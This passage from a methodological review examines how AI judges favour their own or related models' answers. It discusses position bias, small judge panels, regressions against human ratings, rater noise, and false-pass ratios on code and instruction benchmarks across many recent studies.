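The first term covers cases where the judge picks the first answer both times, and the second term covers cases where it picks the second answer both times. Gemma's rate of 78.8% corresponds to choosing the first answer about 88% of the time, and Yi's rate to about 63%. The formula would fit a preference for the second answer equally well, but the judges in this panel chose the first answer 77.8% of the time. A rate below 50% doesn't show why a judge reversed its choice, so the reversals by Llama and Qwen could come from carelessness, mild position bias or both.

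Averaging the two orders removes position bias from the lift, because a verdict that reverses with the order gives each candidate half a unit. But it also removes any real preference the judge had on that pair. More than half of the verdicts reversed, so the lift of 0.067 probably understates how much the judges favoured relatives when content decided their verdict. The average lift among pairs with consistent verdicts was 0.211, but this isn't a corrected estimate, because those pairs are a selected group and many more of them came from the Qwen judge than from the Gemma judge.

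Position bias can also hide or imitate self-preference in individual cases. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) found that position decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts on its own product descriptions, against 26% of its verdicts on other models' descriptions. Its support for its own text rose from 0.63 to 0.83 once Żatuchin dropped the verdicts that position had decided. Mixtral 8x22B's apparent preference for its own text, by contrast, almost disappeared after the same correction. Averaged over the cases with enough data, however, position bias was about as common when models judged themselves as when they judged others.

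### Smaller panels disagree

Three of the judges that Awuni and colleagues used have also graded writing advice, a different kind of text. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B compare advice from smaller models of the same three families. They calculated the same column comparison, in percentage points of win rate. Gemma's lift was 3.8 points and Llama's was 2.6, but Qwen's was −2.8, meaning that the Qwen judge chose advice from Qwen models less often than the other two judges did.

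The same Qwen judge had a lift of 7.6 points on general chat prompts. Stahl and colleagues report no margins of error, and many of their candidates had extra training to write good advice, which may have made them less like other models in their families. Even so, the contrast suggests that a judge's lift depends on the task, and that a figure from one test set is a poor guide to the lift on another.

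Grids with only two judges are common because many teams check for bias by adding a second judge from another company. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) asked models to work out what the parts of small neural networks do. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged the explanations, including their own. The table shows their average scores for description quality and for how often a model identified the network's task.

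| Measure | Judge | GPT-5.4's explanations | Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description quality | GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Description quality | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Task accuracy | GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Task accuracy | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Both judges preferred Gemini's explanations on both measures. Subtracting Gemini's score from GPT's for each judge, then subtracting the Gemini judge's result from the GPT judge's, removes the effects of explanation quality and judge leniency. This gives (0.48 − 0.60) − (0.58 − 0.67) = −0.03 for description quality and (0.73 − 0.85) − (0.67 − 0.90) = +0.11 for task accuracy.

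Each result is the sum of two lifts, one per judge, so the average lift is −0.015 for descriptions and +0.055 for task accuracy. The task-accuracy figure is close to what Awuni and colleagues found, but it is based on 84 tasks and amounts to about nine verdicts. Each judge was also one of the candidates, so any favouritism here is self-preference and may not extend to related models. Khan and colleagues reasonably conclude that neither judge consistently favoured its own side.

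Other checks on recent models find favouritism near zero. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded each other's answers against a detailed rubric, and the same double subtraction gives about −0.01. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026), a benchmark on keeping track of business projects, used GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judges. They ranked five systems in the same order, and the GPT judge gave the Claude family's answers a larger lead than the Claude judge did. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) adapts the leave-one-judge-out comparison to right-or-wrong marking by counting how often one judge passes an answer that the two others fail. None of its three judges did this meaningfully more often for its own developer's models, but the judges agreed on more than nine answers in ten, so there were few answers where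 favouritism could have appeared.

By contrast, *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, found that judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable when it came from their own model family. This result comes from a regression on 7,489 verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, with a separate effect for each judge and each candidate.

A near-zero result from a small grid is weak evidence of fairness. Żatuchin's analysis shows why. It used data from an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models, all from 2024 or earlier, chose between human and machine descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models had written the machine descriptions. Żatuchin compared the cells where a model judged its own text with all the others, which is how Awuni and colleagues calculate their average lift. The result was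 +0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046. The two OpenAI models, the only relatives in the grid, showed slightly less support for each other than the rest of the grid predicted. (Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in whether models share one taste, but the data are public.)

An analysis of the 21,828 individual choices seemed to show significant self-preference. Żatuchin rejects it because the cells varied about four times as much as chance in the individual choices could explain. Each pairing of judge and candidate has its own quirks, and thousands more choices by the same pair only measure those quirks more precisely. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) has the same problem with its ten judges, which differ too much for an average to describe them. When the regression allows each judge its own degree of self-preference, the average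 estimate stays the same, but its margin of error grows and it is no longer significant.

Adding judges therefore helps more than adding verdicts. Żatuchin calculates that a five-model grid with 200 verdicts per cell would detect a true premium of 0.05 about 66% of the time, and that 3,000 verdicts per cell would raise this to 85%. Eight models with 200 verdicts per cell would do as well, with far fewer verdicts in total. A grid with two judges would usually miss an effect of the size that Awuni and colleagues report. Their own panel has only four judges, so their placebo result (p = 0.038) is a better guide to how far the finding generalises than the much smaller p-value from the prompts.

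The grids don't all measure the same thing. Żatuchin also analysed a 2024 grid in which four models answered questions using two passages, one found by a search and one written by a model. The own-model premium was 0.148, and models relied on passages by their relatives almost as much as on their own. But a model's passage repeats claims the model would already make, so this premium may reflect agreement on facts rather than a preference for familiar prose.

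### Favouring relatives or marking down outsiders

A pairwise verdict depends only on the difference between the scores a judge gives two answers. The Gemma judge reaches the same verdict whether it adds a point to Gemma's answer or takes a point off Llama's. We therefore can't determine from pairwise verdicts alone whether it favours Gemma or penalises Llama, however many we collect.

The totals also can't show whether judges overrate their own families or underrate the others. Each judge in the panel of Awuni and colleagues had 2.00 units of support to give, so whatever its own family gained, the other three families lost. Own-family cells averaged 0.551, about 0.05 above the mean, and the other cells averaged 0.483, about 0.017 below it. The loss is a third of the gain because three families share it, and that ratio would be the same under either explanation. In the story-feedback study,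 the Gemma judge's support for Gemma was 3.8 points higher than the other judges', and its support for Llama was 5.1 points lower. The Llama judge's support was 2.6 points higher for Llama and 4.2 points lower for Gemma. Each judge could be favouring its own family or marking down the other's style.

Because the total is fixed, one judge's bias also changes the other judges' lifts. Suppose only the Qwen judge were biased, and it gave Qwen an extra 0.09 by taking 0.03 from each of the other three families. Average support for Llama among the judges in its baseline would fall by 0.01, so the unbiased Llama judge would show a lift of 0.01. In the real panel, this matters most for Llama, which has the smallest lift, at 0.034. If every judge takes support equally from the three other families, about 0.02 of that lift comes from the other judges favouring their own families, and the rest comes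 from the Llama judge.

Separate scores can help show whether a judge ranks its own answers higher because it is generous to them or because it is harsh on its rivals' answers. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. The most likely explanation is that Terra is a strict judge that marks its rivals down even further. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers 2.94 places higher and also scored them 0.32 points higher, so its self-preference comes partly from scoring them generously.

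Comparing judges on the same answers shows only whether a score is high or low relative to the rest of the panel. Wang and colleagues prove that the judges' gaps on any one answer sum to zero. If one judge in a panel of five adds a point to a related model's answer, its gap is +1, and each of the four fair judges appears to mark the answer 0.25 too low. Telling whether one judge was generous or four were harsh requires a measure of quality from outside the panel.

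## Adjusting for quality with human ratings

Human ratings can provide a measure of answer quality that doesn't depend on AI judges. A researcher has people score the same answers as the judge, estimates the score the judge usually gives to answers with a given human rating, and checks whether it scores answers from related models higher than that. Human ratings can reveal a mistake that every judge on a panel makes. But human raters often disagree, and their disagreement can make a judge appear to show favouritism when it doesn't.

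### When the whole panel shares a taste

Comparing judges with each other understates favouritism when they all overrate the same style. Suppose the GPT judge overrates GPT answers by 0.5 points for polish that doesn't improve their quality, and the other judges overrate them by 0.4 points for the same reason. The measured favouritism is then only 0.1 points.

Models seem to share preferences that people lack. In the product descriptions that Żatuchin re-analysed, all five models chose GPT-4's text over human-written text 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose it 36% of the time. This gap between models and people is roughly ten times the largest extra preference for a model's own text that is consistent with the data.

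The same pattern appears, less strongly, in *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation. Its AI judges' scores correlated with one another at about 0.83, but with individual human raters' scores at only 0.65. Some of that gap arises because people are less consistent, with an agreement coefficient of 0.69. If judges and people were measuring the same thing with different amounts of noise, a typical judge's scores should correlate with a typical person's at about √(0.83 × 0.69) = 0.76. The observed correlation of 0.65 is lower, which suggests that the judges share something that people don't.

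Noise can also exaggerate such differences. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had three AI judges and 151 people rate how wordy various models were. The judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, while the people's correlated at 0.44. But the human ratings had a reliability of 0.31, meaning that only 31% of their variation reflected stable differences between models. Correcting for this raises the human correlation to 0.44/√0.31, or about 0.79, which closes most of the gap. Contreras's broader warning that agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share still holds.

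### A regression with a human reference

Spiliopoulou and colleagues use human scores to set the mark that a judge would normally give. Their regression splits each score from an AI judge into six parts:

judge's score = leniency + sensitivity × human score + self term + family term + dimension effect + error

Leniency is a constant for each judge. Sensitivity is how much the judge's score rises when the human score rises by one point, so a judge whose scores fall in a narrow range has low sensitivity. The self term applies only when the judge scores its own answer, and the family term only when it scores an answer from another model in its family. The dimension effect accounts for aspects of quality, such as conciseness, on which AI judges generally score higher or lower than people do.

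In the team's illustration, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8, a self term of 0.25 and no leniency. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives an unrelated model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own answer 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. With a family term of 0.10, it would give a sibling model's equally good answer 0.50.

The equation has no separate effect for each candidate, so it can't distinguish a family's favouritism from a taste that all AI judges share. In the example of the polished GPT style, the full 0.5 points would count as the GPT judge's favouritism, even though unrelated judges overrated the same answers by 0.4. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that they assume judges and people have the same preferences on things like length and style.

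### What the human scores revealed

The team took 396 questions and other open requests, and 200 news articles to summarise, from public test sets. Nine models answered all 596 prompts, giving 5,364 answers. Three trained raters scored every answer on six dimensions: completeness, conciseness, logical robustness, logical correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness to the source. The regression used the average of their scores. The same nine models then acted as judges, using the same scoring guide.

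| Family | Judges | Self-preference | Favour towards relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o | Positive | Positive |
| Claude | Claude v2, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Positive for 3.5 Sonnet, almost none for the others | Positive |
| Llama | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B | Negative for 8B | None found |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B, Mistral Large | Little or none overall | None found |

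Family favouritism didn't depend on self-preference. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet hardly favoured themselves, but like the rest of the Claude family they tended to favour related models, so a test for self-preference alone would have missed their bias.

Llama 3 8B graded its own answers most harshly on faithfulness. Human raters saw little difference between the models on that dimension, but the Llama judges gave low scores, especially to their own answers.

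The effects were small, but large enough to swap two strong models in a ranking. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, out of a maximum of 1, and the team compares the size of the self-preference to the 0.02 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The team also used 90% confidence intervals, a looser standard than the usual 95%. The Llama and Mistral families had only two models each, so the failure to find favouritism there is weak evidence that none exists.

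### Changing the assumptions

Spiliopoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways. Judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this link effectively disappeared once the regression included the human scores. Controlling for length left the estimates almost unchanged. The main conclusions also held when the team allowed a curved relationship between human and AI scores, and when they treated the scores as ordered categories. When they removed the weakest models, self-preference shrank slightly but remained significant for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the GPT and Claude judges still favoured related models. Most judges showed more self-preference on open questions than on summaries.

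An older dataset with ratings from crowdworkers gave similar results. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 both favoured their own answers, and GPT-4 also favoured those of a related model.

The most useful check replaced the human scores with scores from AI judges. The team removed one model family's answers and verdicts from the comparison at a time, then used that family's judges as the reference for the remaining answers. For example, when the GPT models supplied the reference, there were no GPT answers for them to favour. The GPT and Claude judges still favoured models from their own families, and Llama 3 8B still underrated its own answers.

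A taste common to all AI judges would raise the reference as well as the judge's score, so most of it would cancel out. In the polished-style example, the estimate would fall from 0.5 to about 0.1. Shared taste therefore probably doesn't explain the whole family effect, though the check doesn't measure how well either set of scores matches real quality.

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* applies a version of this regression to newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4, using the other judges' average score as the reference. Two of the six judges gave lower scores to other models that generate text the same way they do. Generating text the same way, unlike belonging to the same family, may not lead to favouritism at all.

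### How noisy ratings can look like favouritism

Spiliopoulou and colleagues warn that variability among raters can inflate their estimates. Some differences between human scores are random error, which the AI judge doesn't respond to, so the regression underestimates the judge's sensitivity to quality. If the true sensitivity is b and the reliability of the human scores is r, the estimate is about b × r.

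Now suppose the judge is fair, but its relatives' answers really are better than the others by D. The judge scores them higher by b × D. The regression expects a gap of only b × r × D, and it assigns the rest to the family term:

false favouritism = bD − brD = b(1 − r)D

With b = 0.8, r = 0.5 and D = 0.05, the fair judge scores its relatives 0.04 higher. The regression attributes 0.02 of this to quality and the other 0.02 to favouritism, which is about the size of the reported effects.

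A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for these ratings. The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), averaged 0.28 across the six dimensions. Averaging three raters' scores cancels some of their errors. If those errors are independent, the averaged score has a reliability of about 3α/(1 + 2α), or 0.54. The table applies the same formula to each dimension.

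| Dimension | Agreement (alpha) | Reliability of the three-rater average | False favouritism if b = 0.8 and D = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.011 |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.011 |
| Logical correctness | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.017 |
| Conciseness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.026 |
| Faithfulness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.026 |
| Logical robustness | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.027 |

The raters' raw agreement looks much better, with all three choosing the same score 81% of the time. But when most answers deserve high marks, raters can agree often without distinguishing good answers from slightly better ones, and the regression depends on that distinction. On the other hand, a true advantage of 0.05 is large, since most models' average scores fell within a range only twice that size. The real advantages may have been smaller, particularly on dimensions where nearly every answer did well, which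 would make the false favouritism smaller too.

Noise can also make a fair judge look harsh, because D is negative when the judge's relatives are worse than the competition. The self-preference results fit the formula well. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two strong models, seemed to favour themselves, while Llama 3 8B, one of the weakest, seemed to mark itself down. But noise is a poor explanation for Llama's harshness on faithfulness, because people saw little difference there, so D must have been small.

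Noise also doesn't easily explain some of the family results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the scores of Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and GPT-4o's only relative was GPT-3.5 Turbo. These older models were probably no better than the average competitor, so noise should have hidden favouritism towards them, not created it. The evidence is therefore somewhat stronger for family favouritism than for self-preference, even though the formula applies to both.

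Researchers can reduce the problem by hiring more raters, or by dividing the estimated sensitivity by r before calculating the family term. Merging the ratings into a single label only hides it. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that when raters disagree, comparing AI judges with a merged label often makes them appear to match or surpass people. Hiring more raters can't remove errors that people share. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points to people's bias towards authority and their difficulty in assessing long or complex answers.

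### Human labels in a fully crossed panel

Awuni and colleagues also checked their four-family panel against human opinion. Three researchers with graduate training in language processing labelled 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Before the analysis, the team excluded one labeller under rules it had set in advance, partly because that person agreed little with the others. The remaining two agreed on 266 pairs, with a kappa of 0.48 (another coefficient on which 0 means chance agreement). All four AI judges gave usable verdicts on 248 of those pairs.

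Without the human labels, the same-family coefficient on these pairs was 0.370 in log-odds, which means that a judge's odds of supporting an answer were about 45% higher when the answer came from the judge's own family. Adding the labels raised the coefficient to 0.382, a negligible change given a standard error of 0.06.

This result is little evidence that quality doesn't explain the favouritism, because the labels could hardly have changed it. When people prefer Qwen's answer to Llama's, for example, the panel includes the Qwen judge's support for the better answer and the Llama judge's support for the worse one. Both are same-family verdicts, so across the pair a same-family verdict is no more likely than any other to concern the better answer. D is therefore zero by design, and so is b(1 − r)D, however noisy the labels are.

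In a linear regression, adding the labels would not have changed the coefficient at all. But the team used a logistic regression, where adding any variable that helps predict the verdicts tends to raise the other coefficients slightly. Random labels would also have left the coefficient almost unchanged.

The human labels contained some information. They predicted the judges' verdicts, with a coefficient of 0.416, and the panel matched the human consensus on 57.1% of pairs, compared with 42.1% for always guessing the most common label. But the labels do not show whether a related judge notices real merits that the others miss. A researcher could test this by checking which side people took on the pairs where the Qwen judge disagreed with the rest of the panel. With two labellers who disagreed on a third of all pairs, the test would probably detect only a large difference.

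### Newer judges

Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected their AI verdicts in November 2024, and today's judges are much more capable. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer judge, GPT-5, with people. Participants used GPT or Claude models to make images, job-application messages and joke acronyms. GPT-5 and three human raters then scored 54 submissions per task from 1 to 5, and the raters didn't know which model had helped.

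| Submissions made with | GPT-5's average score | Human average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 3.85 | 3.52 | +0.33 |
| Claude models | 3.56 | 3.40 | +0.15 |

(The Claude gap differs from its printed averages by 0.01 because of rounding.)

GPT-5's extra generosity towards GPT submissions was 0.18 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The human raters' scores correlated with one another at only about 0.30, but random errors in those scores only make the result less certain. They don't bias this comparison as they bias the regression, because it subtracts group averages instead of estimating a sensitivity from individual scores. The comparison assumes that GPT-5 spreads its scores as widely as people do. GPT-5 also helped make some of the submissions, so the figure includes self-preference. With no second AI judge for comparison, it may also include a preference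 for GPT's style that other models share.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) reports a larger effect in tests of AI customer-service agents from six developers on retail and airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored conversations higher than GPT-5.5 did, and on a seven-point scale this gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for the others. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 as the judges, the difference was 0.67 points. These figures compare two AI judges without using human scores, so they could combine Claude's favouritism towards Claude agents with GPT's favouritism towards OpenAI agents.

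Three people also rated 150 of the conversations and agreed well, with an alpha of 0.79. A mostly automatic check recorded whether each agent had completed the customer's task. Agents had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations that people rated as satisfying, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. Consistent human ratings can therefore be a poor measure of whether an answer is correct.

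## Testing judges on answers that can be checked

When a program can check the answers, for example by running code against tests, a researcher can look only at the wrong ones. A judge that marks a wrong answer as correct has made a mistake, regardless of the answer's style. If it makes this mistake more often for models related to it, it may be favouring them.

### The false-pass ratio

Pombal and colleagues take the yes-or-no items that a candidate failed, such as an instruction in a prompt or a test of a program, and count the share that the judge wrongly passed. To allow for leniency, they divide the share for the judge's own answers by the share for unrelated models:

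self ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ average share for unrelated models

family ratio = average share of its relatives' failures that the judge passes ÷ average share for unrelated models

By definition, the relatives exclude the judge. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. In this invented example, every model failed 100 items.

| Judge | Own failures passed | Relatives' failures passed | Unrelated failures passed | Self ratio | Family ratio |
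|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 70 | 60 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| Strict | 21 | 11 | 1 | 21 | 11 |

Both judges pass 20 more of their own failures than of unrelated ones, and 10 more of their relatives'. The strict judge's ratios are far larger only because it rarely passes an unrelated failure. If it had passed two of those instead of one, its self ratio would have halved to 10.5. Even if the lenient judge passed all its own failures, its self ratio would be only 1.67. The ratio therefore tends to overstate favouritism in accurate judges and understate it in inaccurate ones, so it is best read alongside the gap in percentage points.

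### When a judge is right to prefer itself

Chen and colleagues distinguished legitimate from harmful self-preference. They had eleven judges from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compare their own answers with those of seven fixed opponents. The tasks were mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions about facts, and short programming exercises.

Models that solved more of the tasks were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. They also chose their own answers more often, and these choices were mostly correct. When Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B chose their own answers, each was correct 97% of the time in mathematics and between 81% and 89% of the time on the other tasks.

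These figures don't show that the judges were fair, because a judge that always chose its own answer would do just as well if that answer was usually the right one. Cases where the judge was wrong and its opponent was right are more revealing. In these, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on factual questions, though it did so in only 55% and 52% of all comparisons.

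The 86% is less reliable than it looks because it is a plain average over seven opponents. The rate was 100% against five of them but only about 50% against GPT-4o and Mistral Small. The five were weaker models, which rarely solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so the 100% rates probably come from very few cases. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether judges favour related models.

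### Twelve judges on instructions and code

Pombal and colleagues also tested how judges grade models from their own family, using twelve models from five families as both judges and candidates. Their two checkable benchmarks were IFEval, whose 541 prompts include the "No commas" item, and LiveCodeBench, from which they used 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests. The table shows the results on code.

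| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated failures passed | Gap in points | Self ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 36.1 | 20.15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 16.6 | 5.97 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 15.8 | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 13.0 | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 15.7 | 1.71 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.9% | 9.0% | 4.9 | 1.54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 19.9 | 1.34 |
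| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 11.4 | 1.17 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 30.4% | 28.1% | 2.3 | 1.08 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.4 | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | −1.8 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | −1.3 | 0.83 |

(The gaps come from unrounded rates.)

Eight of the twelve judges had a self ratio significantly above 1. GPT-5 stands out on both measures, but its ratio of 20 is so high largely because it passed a tiny share of unrelated failures. Llama 4 Maverick ranks seventh by ratio but has the second-largest gap.

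The 95% interval for GPT-5's ratio, 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow. Pombal and colleagues calculated it by resampling individual test verdicts, as if each were independent. But a problem has about 32 tests on average, so GPT-5's 337 failed tests could come from little more than ten programs. If GPT-5 wrongly judges one of its programs to be correct, it may mark many of that program's failed tests as passed.

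On IFEval the self ratios were much closer to 1, from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were significantly above 1. GPT-5 again had the highest, but it had failed only 32 items and, as judge, wrongly passed 7 of them, so its interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. Gemma 3 4B passed 141 of its own 143 failures and 96% of those by unrelated models, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 however biased it was.

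Pombal and colleagues also compared grading formats on IFEval, using only the open-weight judges. Self-preference was significantly worse when judges picked the better of two answers than when they checked each instruction separately. Giving each answer one overall score was about as good as checking the instructions. One possible reason is that a judge recognises its own answer more easily when a rival's appears next to it.

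### Did the judges favour their relatives?

The published family ratios on code are 11.91 for GPT-5, 8.95 for GPT-OSS-120B, and between 0.94 and 1.70 for the other judges. These figures appear to include the judge's own answers, although the definition excludes them. GPT-5's only relative in the study is GPT-OSS-120B. In a separate head-to-head comparison, GPT-5 passed its own failures 5.49 times as often as GPT-OSS-120B's. GPT-5's ratio for its own answers is 20.15, so its ratio for the relative alone should be 20.15/5.49, or 3.67. The average of 20.15 and 3.67 is 11.91, the published family ratio. The same calculation reproduces GPT-5's family ratio on HealthBench, the medical benchmark, to within rounding.

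After this correction, GPT-5 passed about 7% of its relative's failures, compared with 1.9% for the average unrelated model. Even that difference may not be family favouritism, because GPT-5 also passed about 6% of the failures of Claude Sonnet 4.5, another strong coder. The results for the two Claude judges are better evidence of family favouritism. Their corrected family ratios are about 1.7 for Haiku and 1.5 for Sonnet, nearly as high as their self ratios. But each has only one relative in the study, so the result could reflect something particular to that pair.

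A larger study, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), found a broadly similar pattern. It had models check solutions to tasks from nine benchmarks, including logic puzzles, mathematics and factual questions. Among the 21 models in the main comparison, better solvers were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own families, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The study counts Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, so it may understate this difference.

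### Are strong models' mistakes harder to spot?

A fair judge could still have a high false-pass ratio. The ratio compares mistakes in the judge's own answers with mistakes in other models' answers. If the judge is a strong model, it makes few mistakes, and those may be subtle enough to fool any judge, while the other models' mistakes may be much more obvious.

Strong models' mistakes are often harder for judges to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that strong models tend to build a consistent argument on an early mistake, which judges often accept, while weak models make surface errors such as contradicting themselves. Pombal and colleagues found the same pattern on LiveCodeBench. They measured how hard each program was to grade by the average accuracy of all twelve judges. Programs that the judges graded with below 70% accuracy accounted for 65% of GPT-5's failed tests but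 only 19% of Gemma 3 4B's.

To control for this, they recalculated the self ratios within groups of programs of similar difficulty. Here are the results for the four strongest coders.

| Judge | 50–60% accuracy (hardest) | 60–70% | 70–80% | 80–90% (easiest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.74 | 14.66 | 7.36 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.13 | 1.98 | 3.98 | 7.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.86 | 1.33 | 2.06 | 2.76 |
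| Qwen 3 235B | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 2.28 |

If difficulty fully explained the ratios, they would fall to about 1 in every group. GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed far above 1 in three of the four groups. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio fell almost to 1 in the hardest group shown, so difficulty may explain much of its overall ratio.

The check leaves some doubt because its measure of difficulty is crude. A program's average includes the tests it passed, so a program with one subtle bug can look easy to grade. The average also includes grades from the judge being tested for bias, so when that judge wrongly passes its own programs, they look harder to grade.

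A stricter check uses only tests that two models both failed. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, there were 209 such tests. As the judge, GPT-5 wrongly marked its own program as passing these tests 5.45 times as often as it did Claude's (95% interval 3.07 to 12.80). This check holds the test constant, but GPT-5's wrong program could still be more convincing than Claude's.

Comparing several judges on the same wrong answers holds the answers constant, but differences in the judges' leniency can then affect the comparison. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B passed 44.5% of its own wrong programs. An unrelated judge, Gemma 3 12B, passed 60.0% of them, and a larger relative, Qwen3-8B, passed 25.7%. These rates alone don't show whether any judge favoured Qwen, because the judges differ in skill and strictness. Strictness also depends on the wording of the prompt. Llama 3.1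 8B passed none of the wrong programs with a strict prompt and 92% with a balanced one.

When two judges grade each other's failures, researchers can control for both difficulty and leniency. The published results, with the corrected family ratios, allow this for GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

| Judge | GPT-5's failures passed | GPT-OSS-120B's failures passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40% | 20% |

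Both judges passed GPT-5's failures more often than GPT-OSS-120B's, so GPT-5's mistakes seem to be harder to spot. GPT-OSS-120B was twice as likely to pass GPT-5's failures as its own, and GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failures as GPT-OSS-120B's. Difficulty seems to account for only a factor of two. Dividing 5.5 by 2 gives about 2.75, which is the two judges' self-preference multiplied together, or an average factor of about 1.7 each.

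This estimate is rough because it assumes that hard mistakes raise both judges' false-pass rates by the same factor, and it leaves out any favour the two relatives show each other. Still, 1.7 is probably a better guide than the headline ratio of 20 to how much a judge favours itself over a comparable model. Judges outside the family also had trouble with GPT-5's mistakes. A majority vote of five judges from different families passed them about four times as often as it passed unrelated models' failures.

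### Replacing the judge's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues control for question difficulty by testing the judge twice on each question. They start with a question that the judge got wrong and a reference model got right, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. They then replace that answer with another model's wrong answer and ask the judge again. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54.1% and for other models' wrong answers with an average probability of 34.1%, a self-preference of 20 percentage points.

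The team applied this test to earlier experiments covering 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers.

| Judge and task | Vote for own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
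| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 27B, factual questions | 43.2% | 0.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

A judge that tossed a coin would vote for its own wrong answers half the time and for other models' wrong answers just as often, so comparing the two rates would remove all of its apparent self-preference. The test seriously challenges the harmful self-preference that Chen and colleagues reported, because they did not make this comparison. The 89.6% does not imply that the ratios of Pombal and colleagues are ten times too high, because those ratios already compare the judge's failures with other models'.

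The remaining self-preference is concentrated in certain judges, such as the larger Qwen 2.5 models, which still clearly favoured their own answers on several tasks. Another model's wrong answer could still be less convincing than the judge's, so the team also ran a version in which both had reached the same wrong result. Across mathematics, facts and code, Qwen2.5-72B still showed an excess self-preference of about 8 points and Qwen2.5-32B about 12. News summaries have no certain correct answer to match on, since another AI model decided which summary was better.

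The test offers little support for strong family favouritism. If judges favoured relatives almost as much as themselves, removing relatives' answers from the comparison group should noticeably increase the measured self-preference, but it made only a marginal difference. However, relatives supplied only some of the comparison answers, so the test could easily miss a moderate family effect.

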